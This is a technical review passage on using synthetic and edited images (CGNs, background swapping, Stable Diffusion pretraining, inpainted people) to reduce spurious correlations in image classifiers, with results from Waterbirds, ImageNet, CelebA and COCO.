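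Double-coloured MNIST has 1,000 possible combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour, but its training set contains only ten. Group DRO would have no examples of the other 990 to reweight. The CGN produced missing combinations because its composition formula is fixed in advance. But the test suits the method unusually well, since these images consist of an outline, a fill and a backdrop. Sauer and Geiger also report only average scores over the test set, not worst-group accuracy.

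Someone also has to decide that shape defines the class. Sauer and Geiger show how this could be decided from data, by training one classifier on each label and testing each classifier in environments with different degrees of correlation. The shape classifier scored 85% in all of them. As the correlation increased from 90% to 100%, the digit-colour classifier's score rose from 58.7% to 65.1%, and the background-colour classifier's from 82.5% to 90.2%. Few real datasets include such a set of environments.

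### Shape and background on ImageNet

The first ImageNet test used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which introduced the test, reports that people score 95.9%. Sauer and Geiger's ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21.4%. With CGN images, the shape head scored 54.8%, the texture head 16.7% and the background head 22.9%. With the three heads averaged, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. Sauer and Geiger don't report the shape head's own accuracy on those pictures.

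The heads clearly learned different things, but shape bias is a limited measure. It leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that shape bias measures which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that some of the supposed textures contain outlines of objects from their own class.

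To measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, Sauer and Geiger used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It includes images whose background comes from another picture of the same class and images whose background is random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two sets.

| Training images | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
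|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Random-background images only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The CGN images cut the gap by more than half, but mainly by lowering accuracy when the background fits the class. Accuracy on random backgrounds, the closest thing here to a rare group, rose by only 1.2 points.

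### Two attempts at replication

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments for a reproducibility challenge. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, concluded that the main claims largely hold. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, had more trouble reproducing the results. The table gives test accuracy for classifiers trained on real and CGN images together.

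| Source of the CGN images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger's own result | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Published generator, Bagad and colleagues | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Published generator, Ankit and colleagues | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Retrained generator, Ankit and colleagues | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

The published generators mostly gave the expected results, but retraining one was less reliable. Bagad and colleagues found that some digit masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border. They added a loss on mask pixels within three pixels of the image's edge, which made training more consistent and gave an average accuracy of 89.8% on coloured MNIST. Ankit and colleagues instead added a loss on structural similarity, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 77.6% on Wildlife MNIST but fell from 61.1% to 44.8% on coloured MNIST.

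The paper and its code also differ on whether the digit classifiers train on real images. When Bagad and colleagues left the real images out, the Wildlife score rose from 62.8% to 81.4%. A real-versus-synthetic shortcut would explain this, because texture still predicts the label perfectly in the real images. But Ankit and colleagues, using the same published generator, got a slightly lower score without real images (85.1%) than with them (88.4%). Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

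Neither team had enough computing time to repeat the full ImageNet experiment. Sauer and Geiger report training the generator in 12 hours on one graphics card. Both teams estimated that training with the default settings would take more than 200 hours, although Bagad and colleagues later found a configuration file that cut this to about 20. Both teams instead used the published generator and trained classifiers on about 35,000 ImageNet pictures, roughly 35 per class.

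Bagad and colleagues found the same trend as the original study, with a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head and 20.5% for the texture head. Their classifier did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three sets of unusual images, including sketches (11.8% against 24.1%). However, its accuracy on ordinary pictures had also fallen, from 75.6% to 56.8%, so the small training set may explain the poor results.

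Ankit and colleagues found no rise in shape bias, and test accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 11.4%. Something else probably went wrong, since even their ordinary classifier scored only 17.3% on ImageNet-9, compared with 95.6% for Sauer and Geiger's.

### When the parts don't separate

The composition formula has no term for shadows, reflections or water around a bird's legs. Since the composed image has to match BigGAN's during training, the background module presumably learns to draw the shadow, and would then leave a bird's shadow under a teapot placed on that background. Nothing adjusts the object's size to the background either. For example, one published image places a mushroom with a barrel's texture in the sea background generated for a grey whale.

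Sauer and Geiger report that the texture of a small object, such as a bird high in the sky, can include large areas of sky. Bagad and colleagues saw the same problem with kites and skiers. They also saw poor textures for crossword puzzles and failures on crowded scenes.

CGNs are harder to apply when texture defines the class. If the CGN fills a zebra's outline with a brown horse's coat, the shape head is still trained to predict "zebra", so it learns to ignore stripes. In Waterbirds, only the background is spurious, and a classifier should still use plumage as evidence.

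*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues more generally that a fixed set of modules can't handle images whose underlying factors are unknown. The bandages in the skin-lesion photographs are an example. They are neither the lesion's shape nor its texture, and a module that learned them as background would put them behind the lesion. Sauer and Geiger themselves say that medical images may not divide clearly into foreground and background.

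### Diffusion backgrounds and real objects

Sauer and Geiger expected their results to improve with better generators. Diffusion models produce better images than BigGAN, but they don't reliably combine attributes in new ways. *CoInD* (2025) tested them on coloured digits. Models trained on all combinations generated them accurately, even when some were rarer than others, but models trained without certain combinations did poorly at generating the missing ones. This suggests that a diffusion model may generate a rare group better than one with no training images. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) studies the same problem with 40 of 160 combinations held out. Its method starts from one example of the missing combination, which a CGN doesn't need.

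Some recent methods therefore keep the composition formula and replace its parts. *RoboAug* (2026), which makes training images for robots, generates a complete background with Stable Diffusion and pastes the real robot arm and objects onto it without changing their pixels. How the background is made affects accuracy, at least when a generator repaints the area around an object. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), a study of object detection, backgrounds from an inpainting model called IAM lowered accuracy even after filtering, while a different pipeline built on Stable Diffusion raised it.

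Real objects also avoid a weakness of newer generators. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) finds that classifiers trained on images from modern text-to-image models still perform worse than those trained on real images. It names distorted textures and structures, errors in fine detail and a loss of variety as the likely causes.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) applies the formula to Waterbirds using real birds. Roder and Schweighofer marked the bird in 287 images, patch by patch, and trained a small network to find it in the rest. A GAN fills the hole that each bird leaves, and the program pastes birds onto other images' backgrounds. They chose a GAN because diffusion inpainting takes dozens of steps per image. They also repeated the experiment without any rare-group images in the training set. The table gives worst-group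 accuracy.

| Method | All four groups | Without the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping, backgrounds drawn at random | 93.1% | 91.7% |

Swapping beats last-layer retraining by 2.4 points when the training data includes all groups. When the rare groups are removed, its performance barely changes, while methods that depend on rare images do much worse. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Waterbirds itself consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the new training images resemble the test images. On Spawrious, a set of dog pictures generated by a text-to-image model, the change in worst-group accuracy over ERM ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 38.

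The generator contributes little to this. When Roder and Schweighofer filled the holes with the image's average colour instead of GAN output, worst-group accuracy fell by only about two points. Removing the original object matters much more. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) also recombines real objects with inpainted backgrounds, using ImageNet, and accuracy was 25.7 points higher with these backgrounds than with ones that still contained their own objects. Drawing backgrounds from all classes worked better than using only plausible ones, so the CGN's odd combinations may do less harm than its poor textures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the full method improved a ResNet-50's accuracy by half a point and that of some larger networks by several points, whereas the CGN's classifier had lost two.

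Both studies also tested inaccurate masks. A mask that includes some of the old background does little harm, but one that cuts off part of the object sharply lowers accuracy.

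## Filling rare groups with text-to-image pictures: From Fake to Real

A text-to-image model can make pictures of a rare group from just a caption, such as "a photo of a waterbird on land", without the real bird and mask that background swapping needs for each new picture. Deciding how to combine the generated pictures with the real photographs is harder than making them.

One common method, topping up, generates just enough pictures to bring every group to the size of the largest. Another generates the same number for every group and adds this balanced set to the real data. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) argue that both methods let a classifier use the real-versus-synthetic shortcut, and they propose training on real and synthetic images at different times.

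The recipes leave different amounts of background bias in the data, even before a model learns any shortcut. Topping up the smaller groups in Waterbirds takes 9,197 synthetic images and leaves each class evenly divided between land and water, so background alone predicts 50% of the labels correctly. Spreading the same number of images evenly over the four groups only dilutes the original bias, and background still predicts 65% of the labels in the combined data.

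### Pairs from a GAN's latent space

People were adding balanced sets of generated images before text-to-image models existed. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) built one for CelebA with a single GAN in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*. The GAN's generator G turns a vector z of 512 random numbers into a face. The GAN learned from a skewed set of photographs, so random vectors produce a skewed set of faces. To correct the balance, they paired each face with a second one.

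Suppose a classifier has to recognize hats, and hats often appear with glasses. Ramaswamy and colleagues generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers trained on real photographs, and fitted two linear rules to the vectors. The score w_t·z + b_t is positive for faces with hats, and w_g·z + b_g is positive for faces with glasses. Both w_t and w_g have length one. Writing ρ for w_g·w_t, the partner of z is

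z′ = z − 2 × (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − ρ²) × (w_g − ρw_t)

The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed. It is at right angles to w_t, so moving along it doesn't change the hat score. Its dot product with w_g is 1 − ρ², which cancels the denominator, so the glasses score falls by twice its value, which flips its sign. Moving along w_g itself would also add or remove hats whenever ρ isn't zero.

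Ramaswamy and colleagues gave both faces in a pair the label that the hat classifier assigned to the first one, because the first face more often belongs to a common group, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes. They added 160,000 pairs to the 162,770 real photographs and trained on the combined set.

They measured fairness by the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases that the classifier missed, and did not report worst-group accuracy. Averaged over 14 attributes, such as smiling or blond hair, the difference fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points when synthetic pairs were added, while average precision fell from 83.9% to 83.0%. The improvement in fairness depended on the pairing. On validation images, the difference was 16.1 points with full pairs but 19.7 with only the first face of each pair, which was worse than training without synthetic images.

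The method did worst on highly skewed attributes, where the difference was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that trains separate classifiers for men and women and generates no images. False labels may be part of the reason. Men with arched eyebrows make up 2.3% of the training images, and when an edit was meant to produce such a face, the ordinary classifier's eyebrow score changed by 0.41 on average. It changed by 0.09 for women without arched eyebrows, a common group. Either the classifier misjudged the rare faces or the edit had altered their eyebrows.

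A GAN can also learn from the rare images alone, but it needs enough of them. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) found that GAN images increased a classifier's bias against very rare classes, and placed the minimum somewhere between 20 and 50 real images per class. Text-to-image models avoid this limit because they have already learned from other data.

### The shortcut in Waterbirds

The largest Waterbirds group has 3,498 images of landbirds on land. Raising the other groups to that size takes 3,314 synthetic images of landbirds on water, 3,442 of waterbirds on land and 2,441 of waterbirds on water. No synthetic images of landbirds on land are needed.

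| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, land | 3,498 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Real, water | 184 | 1,057 | 85.2% |
| Synthetic, land | 0 | 3,442 | 100% |
| Synthetic, water | 3,314 | 2,441 | 42.4% |

Every synthetic picture with a land background contains a waterbird, so a network that can recognize synthetic images can classify all of these correctly without using the bird's features. It can do well on the remaining images by predicting "landbird" for synthetic water, "landbird" for real land and "waterbird" for real water. This rule is right on 11,311 of the 13,992 images, or 81%. On real test images, the rule predicts the bird from the background alone, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

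The network could do even better by using the bird's features only in synthetic water pictures, where background and source are least informative. It would then classify 13,752 images (98%) correctly and get only the 240 real rare-group photographs wrong. Those photographs now make up 1.7% of the training set instead of 5%, so fitting them would reduce the ordinary training loss even less.

Adding a balanced synthetic set allows a similar shortcut. The network can classify synthetic images by the bird and real ones by the background, which again leaves only those 240 errors. Unlike in topping up, however, the background never predicts the opposite class in the synthetic images.

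### The theorem

Qraitem and colleagues prove that some version of the shortcut is always available. Let Y be the class, B the spurious attribute and G the source of an image, real or synthetic. They assume that one value of B is the more common in one class and another value is the more common in another class, as land and water are in Waterbirds. Then, for every dataset made by adding synthetic images to the real ones,

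P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

In other words, attribute and source together always carry some information about the class.

The paper proves this by contradiction, comparing group counts, but the result also follows directly from the real images. Adding synthetic pictures doesn't change the real ones, so the classes among images with G = real are exactly as skewed as before. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of the birds in real photographs with water backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% in those with land backgrounds. Because these shares differ, they can't both equal the overall share of waterbirds, whatever synthetic images are added.

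This shorter argument also covers cases that the published conditions leave out, such as the CelebA hair task. The theorem as stated doesn't apply there because neither the blond nor the non-blond class has a male majority. But 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and that difference remains among the real images whatever synthetic images are added.

The theorem is therefore true but is little help in predicting how much harm to expect, because it applies equally to one synthetic picture and to a million. A network also can't use a shortcut based on source unless it can distinguish synthetic images from real ones. If generated birds were indistinguishable from photographed ones, the topped-up Waterbirds set would have no usable correlation left between background and class.

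Present generators don't meet that standard. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier research showing that diffusion models leave detectable fingerprints, and when they plotted the features of networks trained on mixed data, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters. The networks could therefore distinguish the sources, but the clusters don't show that they used the difference to choose a label. Heatmaps of a few pictures suggest more strongly that they did. In one, the networks trained on mixed data had used a synthetic dog's foot, which had three toes instead of four. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) also names source-specific signals as a likely reason why synthetic scans can hurt classification, but doesn't test for them directly.

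The theorem covers adding images but not weighting them. Giving equal weight to every combination of class, background and source would remove the correlation, but would double the number of groups to balance. No weighting can achieve this balance in the topped-up Waterbirds set, because its synthetic land pictures include waterbirds but no landbirds.

### Synthetic images first, real ones second

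From Fake to Real, the method of Qraitem and colleagues, trains a network on synthetic and real images in separate stages. The network first trains only on synthetic images, with the same number for every group. It then continues training on the real images, either in the ordinary way or with a method such as Group DRO. Because each stage uses only one source, whether an image is real or synthetic can't help the network predict its class within that stage.

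From Fake to Real generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, filling in the attribute and class in the template "A photo of {bias} {class}". It gave each method the same number of synthetic images and used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. It varied the datasets' bias by removing rare-group images, with bias ratios up to 99.9%.

One of Qraitem and colleagues' three datasets was SpuCo Animals, a set of ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds tend to appear on land and waterbirds on water, while one kind of dog tends to appear indoors and the other outdoors. On this dataset, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) gives a worst-group accuracy of 8.3% for ERM and 36.7% for Group DRO. Qraitem and colleagues' scores are averages over bias ratios from 95% to 99.9%.

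| Training images | Worst group | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real with an added balanced set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real, topped up | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

On the worst group, the two-stage method scored 13.1 points higher than topping up and 23.7 points higher than adding the balanced set. The mixed scores were unstable, with spreads of 8.2 and 5.8 points, but both leads are larger than these spreads. The ImageNet data used to train all the networks may include some of these photographs, so the absolute scores are less informative than the differences.

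On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, the task was to recognize smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.9% without synthetic images to 82.3% with the two stages. Results were similar for a vision transformer, a different type of network, which reached 82.8% with the two stages, compared with 64.9% with topping up and 60.1% with the added balanced set.

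Synthetic pretraining also helped methods that already correct for groups. Averaged over SpuCo Animals, CelebA-HQ and the face dataset UTKFace, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points for Group DRO, 13 for resampling and 4 for last-layer retraining, compared with the same method without synthetic images. The two stages reached 70.3% with ordinary training, and using Group DRO or resampling in the second stage added only about 3 points, so most of the benefit was available without group labels on the real training images.

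### Avoiding the shortcut or extra pretraining?

The two-stage method gives the network more pictures than the real images alone, balances the added ones, and trains on synthetic and real pictures separately. Only the separation is aimed at the shortcut. In an experiment on CelebA-HQ that isolates the effect of balance, Qraitem and colleagues pretrained a network on synthetic portraits with the same gender skew as the real data, and it reached 69.6%. Pretraining on skewed pictures therefore accounted for 10.7 points of the total 23.4-point gain, and balancing them added the other 12.7.

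When the captions named the class but left out the gender, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion generates unequal numbers of men and women by default.

None of these figures measures the effect of the shortcut, because all the networks trained on the two sources separately. The poor result from adding the balanced set on SpuCo Animals isn't clear evidence of it either, because the background still predicts the class in the combined data. A network could learn the old bias without distinguishing synthetic images from real ones.

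Topping up is a better test because it removes the overall correlation between attribute and class. *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the recipes on CelebA, again with smiling and gender, using 20,000 real images at a bias ratio of 90% and averaging the results over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% with real images only, 73.7% with an added balanced set, 75.1% with topping up and 78.5% with synthetic images only. Adding real photographs to the training data thus made results on real test photographs worse for the rarest group. We would expect this from the shortcut, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it more generally to the gap between real and synthetic images. The differences were much smaller on UTKFace.

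The strongest support comes from correcting the mixed data for source (real or synthetic). Qraitem and colleagues applied Group DRO and similar methods to the real data plus the balanced synthetic set, treating each pairing of attribute and source as a separate group. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 52.6% to 69.0%, nearly matching the two-stage method with ordinary training. When both approaches used comparable corrections, the two-stage method led by about 4 points instead of 18. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from correlations that a network could exploit in the mixture, although this experiment can't separate the effect of the source shortcut from that of the original bias, which the synthetic images only dilute.

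Other results fit the theory less well. Training on real images first and synthetic ones second also keeps the sources apart, but on SpuCo Animals it gave no better worst-group accuracy than topping up. The order therefore matters too. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that a model trained in this order overfits the synthetic images.

In an experiment on UTKFace, From Fake to Real also degraded the synthetic faces with blur, noise and coarse pixels, which should have made their source obvious and hurt the mixed recipes most. Topping up fell by 7.0 points and the added balanced set by 7.3, but the two-stage method fell almost as much, by 5.6. Perhaps the networks could already identify the synthetic faces easily, so more obvious artifacts made little difference.

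Tests on synthetic images are also ambiguous. With the added balanced set, worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals was 80.7% on synthetic test images and 48.9% on real ones. This gap could mean that the network uses the animal in synthetic pictures and the background in real ones, but it could also mean that synthetic images are easier to classify. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers' recall, the share of a class they recognize, was 11% to 45% higher on synthetic images than on matched real ones.

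The amount of real data also affects whether mixing is harmful. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added the same 40,000 balanced synthetic slices to medical datasets of different sizes. Adding them to only 500 real slices made the classifier worse. Once the mixture contained about 20,000 real slices, the classifier's average score over ten age and sex groups was higher than that of a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices.

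### Whether fine-tuning brings the bias back

The second stage ends on the biased data, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network might relearn the bias there. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a theoretical reason to expect it. They analyse logistic regression on training inputs that vary only within some subspace W. If gradient descent starts from pretrained weights w_init and runs until it converges, the final weights are

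ŵ = w* + the part of w_init at right angles to W

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Within W, fine-tuning erases everything the pretraining taught.

In a small example, two numbers describe each picture. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If bird and background always match in the real data, all the inputs lie on one line, and w* has the form (c, c). (A few labels must be wrong, or the loss has no minimum.) Pretraining on balanced synthetic pictures might give the weights (2, 0), which use only the bird. Fine-tuning keeps the part of these weights at right angles to the line, (1, −1), so it ends at (c + 1, c − 1). A waterbird on land, (1, −1), then scores 2 and gets the correct label for any value of c. If the weights had started from zero, it would score 0, which favors neither label.

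If the real data include even one waterbird on land, the inputs span both dimensions. No direction is then at right angles to all of them, so pretraining has no effect on the final weights. In practice, though, one image changes the weights very slowly, and training stops long before convergence. Deep networks also learn new features, which logistic regression can't do. Still, the example suggests that synthetic pretraining should help most when the real data contain hardly any exceptions, and that gentle fine-tuning should preserve more of its effect.

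At a bias ratio of 97%, Qraitem and colleagues fine-tuned with ordinary training at very low learning rates, 10⁻⁸ on SpuCo Animals and 10⁻⁹ on UTKFace. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so even if the network saw one image at a time, 20 passes through UTKFace would move a weight by less than 0.001. They also froze the network's batch normalization, which rescales features using averages measured on the training images. The resulting UTKFace network was, for practical purposes, trained on synthetic faces alone.

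On SpuCo Animals, Qraitem and colleagues let those averages adapt to real photographs, which may explain part of the rise from 51.2% after the first stage to 72.6% after the second. Fine-tuning didn't bring back the bias there, but in some settings it hardly changed the weights. Finding such a setting requires validation images from the rare groups, and they guaranteed only ten for each group. In a group of ten, each additional mistake lowers accuracy by ten points.

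Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) independently reran the published code in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, with less favourable results. They compared it with their own variant, which also starts with balanced Stable Diffusion pictures but then freezes the features and fits only the last layer to the real images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the original datasets and for versions with a bias ratio of 99.9%.

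| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | From Fake to Real | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8% | 88.9% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 81.6% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Waterbirds, 99.9% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 57.3% | 69.9% |
| CelebA, 99.9% | 31.7% | 27.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| UTKFace, 99.9% | 31.0% | 30.5% | 55.0% | 67.8% |

On the original datasets, Group DRO on real images beat both synthetic methods by a wide margin, and on UTKFace both synthetic methods did worse than ERM. At 99.9%, Group DRO had too few rare images, and synthetic pretraining usually did far better. This matches the prediction that pretraining matters most when there are almost no exceptions.

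The exception is From Fake to Real on the heavily biased CelebA, where it scored 22.8%, below ERM. Basu and colleagues' variant, which fits only the last layer, scored 77.1%. They argue that updating the whole network risks restoring the bias unless the settings are tuned thoroughly, and the 54-point gap is consistent with that. But their variant also discards the generated pictures that match their captions least well and uses a contrastive loss, which they describe as crucial when the bias is severe, so some of the gap must come from those changes. Plain Stable Diffusion also sometimes failed to produce the requested background, which affected both methods.

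If the last stage has the greatest influence, ending on balanced data could be better. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that networks can inherit biases from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 64 portraits of women, half of them copies with edited hair colour, and it was more robust than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

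Zhao and colleagues take this approach but reverse Qraitem and colleagues' order, training the network on biased real photographs and then on balanced synthetic ones. This raised worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 82.7% and lowered overall accuracy by about one point. The same order had given a much weaker result on SpuCo Animals. Better pictures may explain the difference. In tests with synthetic images alone, using one plain caption per group gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.3%, while using 50 detailed captions written by GPT-4, with varied faces and head poses, gave 78.5%.

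They then restricted which weights the second stage could change. They compared the gradients, the directions in which training would push each weight, for real images, synthetic images with the same bias, and balanced synthetic images. The second stage trained only the weights whose gradients changed a lot when the images were balanced but little when synthetic images replaced real ones. Worst-group accuracy rose by another 1.5 points to 84.2%, a modest gain compared with the 11.2 points from fine-tuning all the weights.

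## Inpainting people to balance a photo dataset: when the edit gives the answer away

Waterbirds has one spurious attribute, which is labelled in every image. In everyday photographs, a person's gender correlates with sports equipment, rooms, colours and much else, most of it unlabelled. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to remove all these correlations at once by keeping each photographed scene and redrawing the person in it. They also tested directly whether a classifier uses traces of the editing. The experiments with From Fake to Real gave only indirect evidence of this.

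Their main dataset was COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and object labels. They kept the pictures whose captions mention a man or a woman, 28,487 for training and 13,487 for testing. The classifiers predict 51 kinds of object, such as ties and surfboards, as well as the person's gender.

### Correlations that resampling leaves behind

An attribute a, such as a surfboard, is correlated with gender g if p(a | g) differs from p(a). Resampling can make these probabilities equal for each labelled object, but combinations of objects can still reveal the gender. Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women. Fifty of the men appear with both a dog and a pizza, and the other fifty with neither. Fifty of the women appear with only a dog, and the other fifty with only a pizza. Each object appears equally often with men and women, so resampling has nothing to correct, but the gender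 can always be identified by checking whether exactly one of the two objects is present.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang showed in *Men Also Do Laundry* that models learn to exploit correlations with several attributes at once, and that single-attribute measures miss these correlations. Balancing every combination isn't feasible, because 51 objects can be present or absent in more than two quadrillion ways. Resampling also can't balance an attribute that nobody has labelled. Hirota and colleagues cite earlier findings that photographs of men and women differ in their colours and in the person's distance from nearby objects.

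### Redrawing the person and keeping the scene

For each photograph, the program masks the largest person, and the second largest if that person takes up enough of the picture. A diffusion inpainting model then fills the mask from a prompt that names a gender, such as "a woman with a dog". It makes 30 versions with a woman and 30 with a man. Replacing the whole person avoids altering people's appearance without their consent.

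If the training set contains one woman and one man for every scene, p(a | g) equals p(a) for everything outside the mask, labelled or not and in any combination. There is no such guarantee inside the mask, where the model may follow stereotypes of its own, such as giving women brighter clothes. Hirota and colleagues therefore rank the 30 versions by three scores and keep the one with the lowest total rank:

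- the similarity between the picture and its prompt, measured by CLIP, a network that compares images with text
- the overlap (F1 score) between the objects a detector finds in the edited picture and in the original
- the closeness of the two pictures in colour after shrinking both to 14 by 14 pixels

Paid workers compared the selected pictures with 300 originals. They found the clothing and held objects similar in 57% of cases, compared with 9% for versions picked at random. The ranking helps a great deal, but the other 43% still differed significantly. The ranking always keeps one version of each edit, whereas a filter like the one in *DDB* (2025) can reject a failed edit altogether. The pictures also keep their original object labels, so if the redrawing removes a man's tie, the picture is still labelled "tie".

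### Two training sets and their results

Hirota and colleagues built two training sets from these pictures. The mixed set contains every real photograph plus an edited copy of each showing the other gender. The synthetic-only set replaces each real photograph with two edited copies, one with a woman and one with a man, though the surroundings are still photographic. Both sets therefore pair every scene with both genders.

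Hirota and colleagues measured bias in two ways instead of reporting worst-group accuracy. For the first, they hid the people in the test pictures, had the network predict gender, and divided the number of predictions for the more often predicted gender by the number for the other. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference, although opposite stereotypes could also cancel out. The second measure, leakage, is how much better a separate classifier predicts gender from the network's object predictions than from the true object labels. Leakage is positive if the network exaggerates the link between objects and gender. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, with object recognition measured by mean average precision (mAP).

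| Training method | mAP | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampling | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Subsampling | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.1 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 63.3 | – | 3.3 |
| Mixed set | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Synthetic-only set | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Adversarial debiasing, which trains the network to remove gender information from its features, had the lowest leakage but lost three points of mAP. The synthetic-only set nearly eliminated the preference for one gender and lost 0.4 points. Hirota and colleagues report that, averaged over three networks, it cut leakage by 46.1% and a similar measure for captions by 74.8%. Since the method can be used without knowing the original person's group, they also used it to vary skin tone. Leakage fell from 3.2 to 2.3 for the ResNet-50 and from 7.1 to 3.7 for Swin-T, a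 small vision transformer.

The mixed set balances the scenes just as well but did much worse on the gender ratio. Its edited pictures aren't spread evenly over the genders. The test photographs have 2.3 men for every woman. If the training photographs have the same ratio, about 70% of the women in the mixed set are edited, compared with 30% of the men, so an editing artifact is evidence that the person is a woman.

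The artifact helps a network even more when combined with the scene. Suppose 90% of the people with surfboards in the real photographs are men. Each edit swaps the person's gender, so 90% of the edited people with surfboards are women. A network can then predict gender by following the stereotype in real photographs and reversing it in edited ones. Qraitem and colleagues proved that this real-versus-synthetic shortcut is always available when synthetic images are added to a biased real set.

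### Inpainting a hand to test for the shortcut

To test whether the networks used this shortcut, Hirota and colleagues made a second copy of the test set. For each picture, they chose a random body part from existing annotations, such as the left hand or the head, and outlined it with a segmentation model. They inpainted only that area, using the picture's caption as the prompt. Redrawing a woman's hand doesn't change her gender, so a network that ignores artifacts should predict the same genders in both copies.

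The table gives the predicted ratio of men to women, first on the original test pictures and then on the inpainted copies. The correct ratio is 2.3 for both. ClipCap and BLIP-2 are captioning models, whose predictions come from words such as "man" and "woman" in their captions.

| Training set | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ClipCap | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
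| Mixed set | 3.7 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 2.3 → 1.8 |
| Synthetic-only set | 1.9 → 1.8 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

After training on the mixed set, all four models predicted "woman" more often when part of the body was inpainted. The ratio of men to women in the predictions fell by 59.5% for ResNet-50, 81.3% for Swin-T, 68.0% for ClipCap and 21.7% for BLIP-2. The share of women in Swin-T's predictions rose from about 24% to over 60%, although the true share was 30%. The effect on BLIP-2 may be smaller because its very low learning rate would limit how much it learned from the new pictures.

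With the synthetic-only set, the ratio changed by no more than 6%. It changed by up to 16% for models trained only on real photographs. Some of the change in these models may come from redrawn heads that look like the other gender, but this can't account for the much larger changes with the mixed set.

On the original test pictures, networks trained on the mixed set had almost the same ratios as those trained on real photographs alone. This is consistent with the shortcut, since the networks could still treat real photographs as before and use a different rule for the edited ones. But leakage fell with the mixed set, so the added pictures still weakened the link between gender and the predicted objects.

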